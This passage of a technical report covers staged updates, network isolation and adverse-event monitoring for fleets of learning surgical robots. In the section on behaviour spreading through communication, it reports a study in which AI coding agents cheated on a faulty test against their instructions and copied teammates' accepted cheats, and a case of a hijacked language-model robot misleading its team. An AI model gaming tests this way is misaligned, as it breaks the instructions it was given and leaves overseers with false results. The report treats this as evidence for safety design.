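The team then planned a staged release, in which the largest web hosts would get the fixes before the public did. News of the flaws leaked the day before the public release on 21 October. Calif also accidentally published a video of its attack, and another company released software containing the fix six hours early (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Attackers had already made their first attempts on 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the public release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

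No wave of mass break-ins followed at first. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) partly credits the early access for large hosts, but notes that the flaws were also hard to exploit. It is therefore hard to know how much the staging helped. By December, security specialists were debating whether they had overreacted, as *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes. The rushed fix was also incomplete, and PHP had to correct it in November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

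Hospitals have good reason to fear a successful attack. When an attack forces hospitals to work without their usual systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Tully and colleagues found a median of about five hours after the CrowdStrike update, though the two figures measure different things. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that admissions fell by 6% at infected English hospitals in 2017 and that these hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments.

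Evidence from medical devices suggests that installation can be slow even when a fix is ready. A security flaw revealed in 2016 in St. Jude Medical's heart devices put an estimated 465,000 patients at risk. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) cites a study in which only 25% of patients received the software update at their next clinic visit, though none of those who received it had a pacing failure. A robot maker may finish a staged release in days while some hospitals take months to install the fix.

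### Separating security fixes from learned behaviour

If the maker of the 1,000 robots released an urgent security fix on the 30-day plan, the robots still waiting for it would be exposed for a total of 28,200 robot-days. Updating 20 robots on the first day, 100 by the second and the rest on the third would reduce that to 1,880. But a maker can safely move this fast only if the fix doesn't also change how the robot treats tissue.

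The maker should therefore store the robot policy separately from the operating system and network software, with its own version number, so that engineers can replace either without changing the other. Before releasing a security fix, they can confirm that the policy file is identical to the previous one. They can also replay recorded sensor data through the robot's software and check that it sends the same commands at the same moments. Timing matters because a fix can slow a computer down, which was one of the PHP team's worries.

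A maker will sometimes be tempted to include a retrained model in an urgent security release, since every hospital will have to install the release anyway. That would send an unproven model to the whole fleet in three days, and a hospital that distrusted the model would have to either run it or leave a known security flaw unpatched.

The following routes are illustrative:

| Change | First group | Release to the whole fleet |
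|---|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw that attackers are using or could soon reach | 20 robots overnight, with no patients | Within three days |
| Fix for a flaw that attackers can't easily reach | 20 robots for a week | With the next scheduled update |
| Retrained robot policy | 20 robots for 15 days, then 100 for 15 | After 30 to 44 days, if the results meet the conditions |

Even the fastest release route sends an update to one group of robots before the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty file was also a security update, and the company would probably have found the fault within minutes by trying the file on a few ordinary computers. Surgical robots are often idle at night, when a technician can install the fix, restart the robot and move its arms without a patient on the table.

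PHP's developers used a similar division. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed another flaw two days after the October fixes, and that it did not get an emergency patch. The fix came with the November updates. Which route to use depends on how easily an attacker could reach the robot. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria advised updating public websites first and treating other devices that use PHP as low risk, provided no untrusted network can reach them. By the same reasoning, a hospital can disconnect a robot that doesn't need a network to operate, and surgeons can keep using it while the maker tests the fix.

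Releasing an update in stages works only if hospitals know which software and versions their robots run. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, many operators were still trying to find out whether they used PHP and how to tell whether the fix had been applied. For a robot, a software bill of materials would list the components it uses, and a version report from each robot would show whether it had the fix.

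Regulation partly allows this separation. Woods and colleagues explain that the FDA treats security updates as routine and seldom reviews them again, whereas a change in how hard a robot pulls could need a new clearance or a predetermined change control plan. The distinction fails if the flaw is in the learned model itself. For example, an attacker might find a pattern that makes the robot misjudge what its camera sees, and a model retrained to resist that pattern could also behave differently on ordinary patients. The maker could switch off the learned function at once, let surgeons work without it, and release the retrained model by the slower route.

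### Fairness to the first patients

Releasing an update in stages exposes the first group of patients to a new version's unknown faults in order to protect later patients. The first group's risk is no higher than if the maker updated every robot at once, but it may be higher than the risk to patients at a nearby hospital that still uses the old version. In the 30-day plan, 600 people have operations in the first stage. They should know before surgery that the robot has a new version, what the maker has and hasn't tested, and whether they can have the operation with the old version or by hand. If the maker assigns hospitals at random to compare two versions, an ethics committee may well regard the release as research and require formal consent.

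The robots that receive an update first should also change from one update to the next. If the same 20 always go first, the same communities take the early risk of every update. The maker could instead draw each first group at random from the hospitals willing and able to monitor the update closely. Hospitals with few technical staff shouldn't always come last either, because their patients would wait longest for improvements and security fixes.

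Rotation doesn't help when only one hospital treats enough of the patients whom an update might harm. With the stitching robot, the fault would show up soonest at the cancer centre, because its patients would suffer most from it. If the maker stopped the release at the fifth failed stitch on irradiated tissue, that would take 12 or 13 operations at the new failure rate of 40%. The old version would have failed about once in that many operations, so irradiated patients would have suffered nearly four extra failures. A test on 20 samples of practice tissue would have had a 95% chance of revealing the same fault. The maker should run that test first, follow it with silent running at the cancer centre, and let the new version stitch irradiated patients only if both go well.

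## Isolating robots from each other and from the manufacturer's systems

A staged release controls only the updates a manufacturer intends to send. An intruder who takes over the update server can skip the stages, and a fault can reach a robot through the hospital's network, a technician's laptop or another robot. Isolation has to close these routes or restrict what can pass along them. The evidence comes almost entirely from attacks on company computers and from robots outside the operating room. There appears to be no public record of an attack spreading between surgical robots through a learned update, so this evidence applies to learned updates only by analogy.

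### The Stryker attack of March 2026

Stryker makes implants, hospital beds, defibrillators and communication systems as well as the Mako robot. On 11 March 2026, an attack disrupted its internal Microsoft systems around the world. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), a series of notices to hospitals, the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping but did not affect any product. The company described the Mako as "not a connected device" and said it remained safe to use. Surgical plans reach it on encrypted flash drives, and an error message appears if a plan doesn't match the expected one. Staff could also plan total and partial knee replacements on the robot itself.

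Stryker at first told hospitals that it had found no malware, but corrected this on 23 March, saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. The company also acknowledged that shipping delays had forced some surgeries that needed personalised implants to be rescheduled. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops and caused the company to lose some procedures, MedTech Dive reports. Stryker's operations did not return to normal until the first week of April.

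The attackers wiped the devices by abusing Microsoft Intune, a service that companies use to manage employees' computers and phones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Becker's *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases* cites a Bloomberg report about a patient in Boston whose hip surgery was delayed after staff had already prepared him for it, because a Stryker representative couldn't deliver a bone-graft kit. Press reports also describe a child whose skull surgery was postponed to April because her implant was stuck abroad.

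The attackers' claims are the least certain details. A group called Handala claimed responsibility on a website that the US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used. It claimed to have wiped 200,000 devices and taken tens of terabytes of data. A security specialist quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* (2026) advised treating such figures cautiously. Lobo's figure covers only laptops, so it neither confirms nor rules out the group's device count.

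The attack is good evidence that keeping robots apart from office systems limits the damage. The attackers could wipe tens of thousands of laptops, but a robot with no network connection can't receive a wipe command. The attack is weaker evidence that isolation protects Stryker's connected products, because the company's investigation found no malicious activity directed at customers, and the attackers may never have tried to cross the barriers around those products. Some products also had protection besides isolation. Several of Stryker's Vocera communication products run on Linux, which the company said was not susceptible to this attack. Vocera Ease runs on Amazon's servers but relies on a Microsoft service to check logins. Stryker said the attack did not affect that service, but a different attack on Microsoft accounts might affect it.

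Isolating the robots did not protect implant deliveries. A working Mako can't help a patient whose implant hasn't arrived, and hospitals in several countries faced shortages in the same weeks, a correlated failure whose common cause lay outside the robot. It happened again in August, when an attack on Boston Scientific disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, according to MedTech Dive's *Cybersecurity*. Hospitals can prepare by stocking standard implants and kits, but they can't stockpile implants made for one patient.

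Some hospitals also cut their own connections to Stryker. US prosecutors said the attack interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. Stryker said that Lifenet, its system for sending patient data from ambulances, worked normally throughout but that some hospitals may have paused transmissions. Both accounts may be true, because a hospital that had disconnected from Lifenet couldn't use it even if it was working. Hospitals should decide in advance which connections they can cut and what staff will do without them.

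Attackers have so far mostly targeted medical technology companies' corporate IT. Seven companies disclosed attacks in the first half of 2026, none involving a compromised device, according to DHI's *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026). This doesn't show that the devices are well protected, because many of the attackers wanted money, and stealing business data is an easier way to get it than attacking devices.

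### Barriers at the manufacturer

The outermost barrier separates the maker's office computers from the systems that build and send robot software. After a phishing attack gave an intruder one employee's access, Intuitive (2026) said in March that its office, manufacturing and robot networks are separate and that hospitals run their own networks. The intruder obtained customers' contact details and company data, but nothing from Intuitive's da Vinci or Ion robotic systems.

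Separating the manufacturer's office network from the system that publishes robot updates stops an attacker from using a stolen office password to send out a malicious update. The separation fails if the two share a login service or a backup system, or if an engineer reads email and publishes updates on the same laptop. It also can't prevent mistakes by the people who publish updates.

Requiring more than one person to approve a release protects against a single stolen account or dishonest employee. After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. It also recommended limiting what each account can do and which devices it can reach. A robot maker could apply both rules to updates. If each account can update at most 100 of the fleet's 1,000 robots (an illustrative limit), a thief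 who steals one account can't reach the other 900 and still needs a second approval to update the 100. Changing the approval rule must also require two people, or the thief could turn it off.

A second approver helps less against an honest mistake, because both people usually look at the same results. With the stitching robot, both would see the improved average and probably approve. The second person would help more by checking something different, such as the results for the cancer centre.

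Digital signatures let a robot check who issued an update. The maker's computer condenses the file into a short code, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The robot recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one number in the model, on the update server or on the way to the hospital, the check fails and the robot rejects the file.

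A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed that exact file, not that the model is safe. The stitching robot's faulty model would carry a valid signature, as would a model that an intruder altered before the manufacturer signed it. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on large general-purpose models, describes compromised software reaching robots through trusted channels. In one study it covers, a compromised software package could steal a robot's security credentials, letting attackers send false commands that passed as authentic.

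Signatures also complicate rollback. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an intruder might try to reinstall it. Setting robots to reject every version older than their own would also block legitimate rollbacks. The manufacturer could instead sign a new order for each rollback, specifying the robots, the version and an expiry date.

### Barriers inside the hospital

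Hospitals can put robots in a separate network segment, where a firewall blocks all but a short list of connections. A surgical robot might need to contact only the maker's update server. The firewall then stops an infected office computer or another robot from connecting to the surgical robot.

Network segmentation protects only the hospitals that set it up properly. In 2022, researchers disclosed security flaws in the TUG, a robot that carries supplies around hospitals, including some that affected the console that manages a hospital's whole fleet. The robots don't have to be on the open internet, but some hospitals had connected them to it, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*.

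Segmenting a network also doesn't stop attacks that arrive over a permitted connection. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, the security researcher BobDaHacker describes a flaw found in August 2025 in the central service that manages Pudu's delivery and cleaning robots, some of which work in hospitals. The service checked whether users had logged in, but not whether they had permission to control a particular robot. An intruder could have sent the robots anywhere, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025). A firewall that trusted Pudu's service would probably have let those commands through. Outsiders could also use the remote access that Unitree had built into its Go1 robot dogs to spy on customers around the world (Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025)).

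In those cases, many robots depended on one service. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of connected humanoid robots, distinguishes this from propagation, in which an error or malicious behaviour passes from one robot to others. Propagation doesn't always need the hospital's network. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots. One of them said an infected robot could infect others nearby and stop new software from being installed, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The attack the researchers published only restarted a robot. Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

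*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, treats this kind of spread as an epidemic. Suppose an infected robot infects β others a day until the hospital isolates it after τ days. The average number that it infects is:

R = βτ

If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching about 1 / (1 − R) robots on average. If β is 0.5 (an illustrative rate) and isolation takes four days, R is 2, and the infection will probably spread until few uninfected robots are left. If isolation takes one day, R is 0.5, and the outbreak reaches about two robots. The survey found that current defences protect each robot separately, with no means of comparing warnings across a fleet or quarantining part of it.

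Surgical robots are less exposed to this danger than delivery robots, which pass one another as they move around a building. In a hospital with three surgical robots, a problem that spreads by radio can disable at most three, whereas the update server in the earlier inventory reached 900 robots. A service laptop that a technician carries from hospital to hospital is a more likely route between surgical robots, so it needs the same protection as the update server.

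Hospitals also need to protect the route by which recordings leave the robot. One way is to let data travel only outward. Moon Surgical's Maestro, for example, uses its wireless links only to send telemetry and logs. The strictest method is a data diode, which has a light source on the robot's side and a light sensor on the other, so no data can travel back. A software rule that blocks incoming data is weaker, because an intruder might change it.

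One-way export stops an intruder from entering through the recording system, but patients' data can still leak and corrupted recordings can still reach the shared model. Learned updates have to come in by another route, which needs its own protection.

### Behaviour that spreads through communication

These barriers block altered files and forbidden connections, but robots that exchange messages could still influence one another through permitted messages. *SoK* cites research in which attackers took over one robot in a team controlled by language models, and its messages led the others to act unsafely.

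*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) showed that bad behaviour can spread among AI agents even when nobody changes the underlying models. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

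Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that saw those cheats, 34% went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

These experiments differed greatly from medical robotics. The agents wrote software, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and surgical robots on the market don't appear to read one another's work. But the study does show that checking files can miss a change in behavior, because the agents' models stayed the same throughout. If makers ever let robots consult a shared log of past operations, they should remove unsafe examples instead of just marking them as rejected. They could also start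 each operation with a clean memory. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat.

### Limits inside the robot

If a bad model gets past every safeguard outside the robot, the robot can still restrict what the model does. In a well-separated design, the learned model runs on its own processor and only proposes movements. A simpler controller, which the manufacturer doesn't retrain, checks each proposal and drives the motors. If the model crashes or responds too late, the controller can ignore it and keep following the surgeon's hands. The surgeon can also switch off the learned function without losing the use of the robot.

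Separation protects the robot from a model that fails in an obvious way. It doesn't help when the model outputs a plausible movement that is wrong for the patient, because the controller has even less information about the tissue than the model does.

Fixed limits on force and speed restrict the damage from a wrong movement. Suppose ordinary tissue tears at 4 newtons and irradiated tissue at 2.3 (illustrative figures). A limit of 3 newtons would stop a malfunctioning model from pulling with 10, but would still allow a pull of 2.6, which would tear irradiated tissue. Lowering the limit to 2 newtons for every patient would protect irradiated tissue but could leave stitches in ordinary tissue slack. It would be better for the surgeon to set a lower limit before operating on irradiated tissue, with no way for the model to raise it.

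Speed limits give people time to react. If an instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second and the surgeon takes half a second to stop it, it travels 10 millimetres before stopping. At 5 millimetres a second, it travels 2.5 millimetres.

A limit can fail if the measurements or plans behind it are wrong. If a force sensor reads low, the model could exceed the limit, and a second checker using the same sensor would miss it too. Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty*, explain that robots for joint replacement keep their movements within predefined boundaries. They consider it extremely unlikely that a cyberattack would directly alter an operation, though this is their judgement, not a test result. They also warn that someone could tamper with the surgical plan beforehand. If the boundaries come from the plan, the robot would stay within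 the wrong ones. Bagaria and colleagues advise surgeons to check that the plan file is intact before loading it.

The maker should keep these limits out of routine model updates. If one file contained both the stitching model and its force limit, one mistake or one stolen key could change both on every robot.

### Telesurgery over a hostile network

A robot under remote control can't disconnect from the network during an operation. Wang, Buehler and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, therefore tell makers to assume that the network between surgeon and patient is hostile and may fail at any time. The console and robot must prove their identities to each other and encrypt everything they exchange. The network must keep each operation's data separate from that of other operations. The surgeon and the team with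 the patient may also read out a shared code to prevent the console from connecting to the wrong robot.

Most of the guidelines' authors work for companies that make or connect surgical robots, including Intuitive, Medtronic and Johnson & Johnson. They know these systems well, but they have an interest in rules their companies can meet. The authors set no maximum delay because they say the acceptable delay depends on the procedure. The guidelines don't cover autonomous robots or AI, so they offer no direct advice on learned updates.

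Security measures can harm patients. Wang and colleagues' guidelines require makers to check that encryption and similar controls don't add too much delay or cause unexpected movement. A system that cuts off suspicious connections would be dangerous if a faulty update made it block legitimate ones during many operations at once. The guidelines also allow operators to withdraw network access from a whole model of robot, which would help contain a compromised fleet. Doing so by mistake would disconnect every robot of that model, so any withdrawal should require two approvals and take effect only between operations.

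If the link fails, the guidelines state that the robot system should end the session, and that fail-safes must protect the patient. They leave the details to the maker. A reasonable sequence might be:

1. Stop the instruments if no valid command arrives within a set time, such as 200 milliseconds (an illustrative figure).
2. Turn off any instrument that cuts or burns, and hold the others still without pulling on the tissue.
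3. Alert both teams, and let the surgeon in the room take control or free the instruments by hand.
4. Discard any delayed commands that arrive later.
5. Resume remote control only after both teams agree, the network has been stable for some time, and the remote surgeon's controls match the instruments' positions.

The robot shouldn't automatically withdraw its instruments, because one of them may be holding a blood vessel closed. The safe state therefore requires the local surgeon. *Protecting procedural care* (Gordon, Ikoma and colleagues, 2022) recommends training operating-room staff to detach a robot from the patient in an emergency.

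Shared networks also affect how many local surgeons a hospital needs. As an illustration, suppose a hospital runs five remote operations at once, each with a one in 1,000 chance of losing its link, and has one local surgeon on call for all five. If the links fail independently, the chance that two or more patients need that surgeon is about one in 100,000. If the links share a network and always fail together, the chance that all five patients need the surgeon at once is one in 1,000. Wang and colleagues recommend independent routes as one way to keep the network available, but two routes that pass through the same cable duct can fail together.

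### Choosing how connected a robot should be

Disconnecting a robot has drawbacks. It can't contribute recordings directly to the shared model, and the phone-packing experiments suggest that small groups of robots learn much less than large groups. It also receives security fixes later and may depend on flash drives, which can carry malicious files past firewalls. Stryker encrypts and checks its drives, but each drive still passes through a computer that someone has to protect.

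The table compares three arrangements for a fleet of 1,000 robots that don't perform telesurgery. The times are illustrative. The last row assumes that 20 technicians each update five robots a day.

| Connection | Hours a week when outsiders could reach the robot | Time to install an urgent fix on every robot | Recordings for training | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 168 | Up to three days, with staging | Arrive continuously | An intruder in the maker's service could interfere during surgery |
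| Scheduled | 1 | Up to ten days, including the wait for a weekly connection | Arrive weekly | A bad update arrives on schedule and stays on the robot |
| None | 0 | Ten days | Arrive only if staff carry them out | Infected drives and service laptops |

Scheduled connections barely slow learning, because a manufacturer that retrains its model every few months loses almost nothing by receiving recordings a week late. They also keep outsiders from reaching the robot over the network during surgery. Security fixes arrive later, but this matters less than it would on a permanently connected robot because attackers have far fewer chances to exploit an unpatched flaw. A bad model can still be installed during an hour-long connection, so these robots also need signed updates, staged rollouts and fixed limits.

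A scheduled connection is probably best for a robot like the stitching one. The hospital could open it at night, when no patient is on the table, and allow an extra connection for an emergency fix. A robot that doesn't need shared learning can stay offline, as the Mako does. Some products can work online or offline. Stryker's SurgiCount can run without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, but it loses some functions, including its link to patients' records.

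A permanent connection is easiest to justify when a robot needs live help from elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues note that the maker's staff can help solve problems during an operation, but they advise makers and hospitals to consider how much live internet access a robot needs. A hospital could open a support connection only when the surgeon asks for it, and let the maker's staff see the robot's status but not send it commands. In telesurgery, the robot needs a live link to the surgeon's console, but that link doesn't have to carry updates or give the maker access.

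## Detecting a shared fault and restoring safe service

Isolation and staged releases won't stop every faulty update, so hospitals and manufacturers also need to detect faults in updates already in use and restore safe surgery. Nearly all the evidence on how to do this comes from ordinary devices and software. Studies of removing bad training data cover learned models, but not robots.

### Why one hospital may miss the fault

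As an illustration, suppose 50 hospitals each perform 40 robotic operations a month, and an update raises the rate of a complication from 1% to 2%. Each hospital would then average 0.8 cases a month instead of 0.4. A given hospital would have a 45% chance of seeing none in the first month, and a single case would look like bad luck. Across all 50 hospitals, the expected monthly total would rise from 20 cases to 40.

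A hospital that investigates whenever it has two or more cases in a month has a 19% chance of catching the fault in any given month, and it investigates needlessly in 6% of months without the fault. If the hospitals pool their cases and investigate when the monthly total reaches 30, they have about a 96% chance of catching the fault in the first month, with a false alarm in about 2% of months without it. Together the hospitals perform 2,000 operations a month, which would take one hospital more than four years.

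False alarms still add up over monthly checks: a 2% rate per check gives about a one in five chance of at least one a year. A maker that tracks ten unrelated complications by the same rule would average one false alarm every five months.

A sequential test doesn't have to wait for the end of the month, because it updates a score after every operation. One version tests whether the odds of a complication have doubled. If p is the patient's expected risk before surgery, the score changes as follows:

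after a complication: add ln[2 / (1 + p)]

after an operation without one: subtract ln(1 + p)

For a patient with a 1% risk, a complication adds 0.68 to the score and an uneventful operation subtracts 0.01. For a frail patient with a 20% risk, the figures are 0.51 and 0.18, so a hospital doesn't set off the alarm just by treating many frail patients. If the maker investigates when the score reaches 4.55 and clears the update when it falls to −2.99, the test has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a doubling. If every patient has a 1% risk, catching the fault takes about 1,100 operations on average, which is about 17 days for the 50 hospitals together and more than two years for one alone.

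*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a risk-adjusted test of this type that detected hospitals with unusual results in a state registry. However, comparing hospitals is a poor way to find a shared fault, because no hospital stands out if complications double everywhere. The maker has to compare the new version with the old one, using either past records or robots it has kept on the old version.

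### Different patients, late complications and software versions

The largest early demonstration of automated monitoring examined the Mynx, a device that closes the hole a catheter leaves in an artery. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) compared 73,124 patients who received the Mynx with similar patients who received other closure devices. The data came from about 1,800 hospitals, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Blood-vessel complications occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx group and 0.8% of the comparison group. The added risk was greater for women, people with diabetes and patients aged 70 or older. A later sample of 48,992 patients confirmed the monitoring system's alerts.

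VUMC News (2017) reports that the first warning came after three quarterly data uploads. The illustrative fleet of 1,000 robots would perform more than 500,000 operations in nine months, so monitoring a learned update requires much more frequent uploads. Resnic and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because doctors already suspected the Mynx and the researchers knew which complications to count.

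Matching patients can't correct for differences in what hospitals write down. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot at two hospitals. Both recorded robot malfunctions in 3.4% of cases, but one recorded limited motion in 31.4% and the other in 1.7%. The first hospital may have had harder cases, or its staff may have noted small restrictions that staff at the other ignored. Comparing each hospital with its own past results avoids much of this problem, as long as its recording habits don't change when the software does.

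Some complications also appear long after the operation. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, examined 86 deaths reported to the FDA between 2000 and 2012 and found that 64 occurred after the procedure. Cancer can take years to return, but the FDA cleared surgical robots for operations such as prostate removal on the basis of 30-day follow-up and has not evaluated them on cancer recurrence or survival, according to Craven (2021), in *FDA updates safety communication for robotically assisted surgical devices used in mastectomy*. In the example of 50 hospitals, if a complication took a month to appear, another 2,000 operations would go ahead with the fault, causing about 20 more cases.

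Every case record therefore needs to include the software and robot policy versions and whether the learned function was on. Suppose only ten of the 50 hospitals have installed the faulty update. The monthly total rises from 20 to 24, which looks like chance. Sorting the records by version would show about eight cases at the ten hospitals, where four are expected, and still about 16 at the other 40. The sequential test would then detect the fault in about three months. Without versions, analysts can only look for dates when the number of reports shifts, a method that *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* applies to aortic stent grafts in Japan. A staged release would make such a date harder to find because hospitals switch at different times.

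### Comparing the warning signs

No single signal is both quick and complete. The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Robot error logs | Within minutes on a connected robot | Wrong movements that the software records as normal |
| Surgeon takeovers | The same day | Errors the surgeon doesn't notice, and differences in surgeons' habits |
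| Changes of surgical method | The same day | Difficult anatomy can look like a robot fault |
| Complications | Hours to years | The patient's illness may be the cause |
| Public adverse-event reports | Weeks to years | Many events go unreported, and nobody counts the operations |

Intuitive recalled one of its stapler reloads over a fault in which the da Vinci indicated that it had finished stapling a blood vessel, but the line of staples was incomplete, according to MedTech Dive. The robot's log would have looked normal. Over about two years, Intuitive received five reports of bleeding linked to this problem, including one death. The recall involved no learned update, but a learned stitching policy that pulls too hard could also log every stitch as complete.

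Takeovers are probably the best early sign of a bad policy, because surgeons may intervene before the robot causes an injury. They become less useful if surgeons get used to the fault and correct it without thinking. Conversions, in which the team abandons the robot and finishes by another method, are rarer and harder to interpret. The Senhance study had three, mostly because of difficult anatomy.

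Several signals are worth collecting even if they overlap. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* (2025) examined 30 randomly chosen hip and knee implants. Registries had flagged 18 and published papers eight, but only six appeared in both groups.

### What public reports leave out

Public reports to the FDA can help identify what can go wrong, but not how often. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. People fail to report some events and describe others inaccurately, and the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. A robot with 50 reports from 5,000 operations has five times the reporting rate of one with 100 reports from 50,000.

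Alemzadeh and colleagues took the missing number of US robotic operations from Intuitive's own publications. They found 10,624 reports over 14 years and a malfunction rate of 0.46% per operation. Hospitals that published their own records had an average rate of 3%, about six times as high. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012, which Alemzadeh and colleagues link partly to a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices and partly to publicity about robot safety. A manufacturer that saw a similar rise after an update could easily misidentify its cause.

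Report categories can also hide a software fault. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, software or computer failures made up only seven of 139 reports on four orthopaedic systems. But 18 reports described a problem with the system's output and 35 concerned usability or human factors, and an error in a learned policy could be recorded in either of those categories.

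Reports can still give early warning if analysts choose a sensible comparison. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* found in hindsight that a signal of pain from pelvic mesh was detectable three years before the mesh was withdrawn from the Australian market in 2017. The signal was stable when the researchers compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh, but its timing varied when they used all other devices as the comparison. For a learned update, the closest comparison is the same robot running its previous version, which would work only if public reports reliably identified the version. The FDA said it planned to replace its device database with a new system in May 2026, but nobody collects counts of operations, so the new system can't supply them.

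### Federated monitoring of clot-removal devices

Hospitals that can't share patient records could still share counts. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, October 2026) tested this idea on catheters that remove blood clots. The study collected 8,617 FDA reports and used keywords to sort 6,491 of them into five types of complication, such as bleeding and broken devices. It then divided the reports among eight "sites", which were seven manufacturers and a group for all the others, with no hospitals taking part.

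The statistical method, called a Gamma-Poisson model, starts with a rough guess at how often a complication occurs and adjusts it as reports arrive. If the guess is equivalent to α events in β years, and a site then has y events in n years, the new estimate is:

estimated rate = (α + y) / (β + n)

In an illustrative example with a starting guess of two events in one year, a site with 30 events in nine years gets an estimate of 3.2 a year, close to its raw rate of 3.3. A site with nine events in a single year gets 5.5, well below its raw rate of 9, because one year is weak evidence. For each complication, a site needs to send only the number of events, y, and the number of years, n, and the server can add these up across sites without seeing any reports.

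Rijhwani set aside a fifth of the events and measured how well each method predicted them. Keeping a separate estimate for each manufacturer scored 3.19, and pooling all the data into one estimate scored 2.93. Higher scores are better, and only the differences between them are meaningful. The advantage was modest and arose because manufacturers' patterns of complications differ, so a central database that allowed for those differences might have done equally well. The score fell sharply when sites added random noise to protect the privacy of individual reports, to 0.47 with the least noise tested and −5.78 at a stricter setting. Standard federated averaging scored even lower, at −26.58, but Rijhwani hadn't tuned it.

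The paper warns against using its results to compare device safety. Its rates are events per year of reporting, not per operation, and some manufacturers report more readily than others.

Hospitals could adapt the method by replacing years with the number of operations on each software version. A shared fault may be visible only in the total across hospitals, so each hospital should calculate how many complications it expects from its own patients, then send its expected and actual numbers to the maker to add up. Many existing registries aren't ready for this. *Medical Devices and Real-World Data* (Alcalde-Herraiz and Prieto-Alhambra, 2026) discusses a review of European heart and orthopaedic registries that found inconsistent data and missing details about patients and procedures.

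### Responding to a suspected fault

Once the evidence is strong enough to act on, the order of the response matters:

1. Protect patients now in surgery. The surgeon decides whether to switch off the learned function, finish by hand or complete a critical step first.
2. Stop new cases on the affected version.
3. Warn every other hospital that uses it, in addition to making any reports the law requires. The warning should identify the version, describe the fault and explain what to do if it appears during surgery.
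4. Copy the robot's logs, video, settings and model file before a restart or reinstallation erases them. If the patient needs an immediate restart, staff should restart the robot and note the time.
5. Roll back to an earlier version that doesn't have the fault.
6. Test the restored version on the cases that revealed the problem, and at the hospital that will use it.
7. Restart in stages, and keep watching the signals that raised the alarm.

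A 2026 recall of the MONARCH, a robot that guides a camera into the lungs, shows why a maker has to check when a fault first appeared before choosing a software version to restore. If the robot's application restarted during set-up, the robot could lose its record of which side of the patient it was on, and an arm might hit the patient or the breathing tube. Johnson & Johnson's Auris Health, which makes the robot, told hospitals to restart the whole system if this happened, so that staff would have to choose the side again. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MONARCH Platform, Bronchoscopy* (2026) lists 173 robots and five software versions, from 2.2.2 to 4.1.1. A hospital that had rolled back from 4.1.1 to 2.2.5 would still have had the fault.

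### Stopping a robot during surgery

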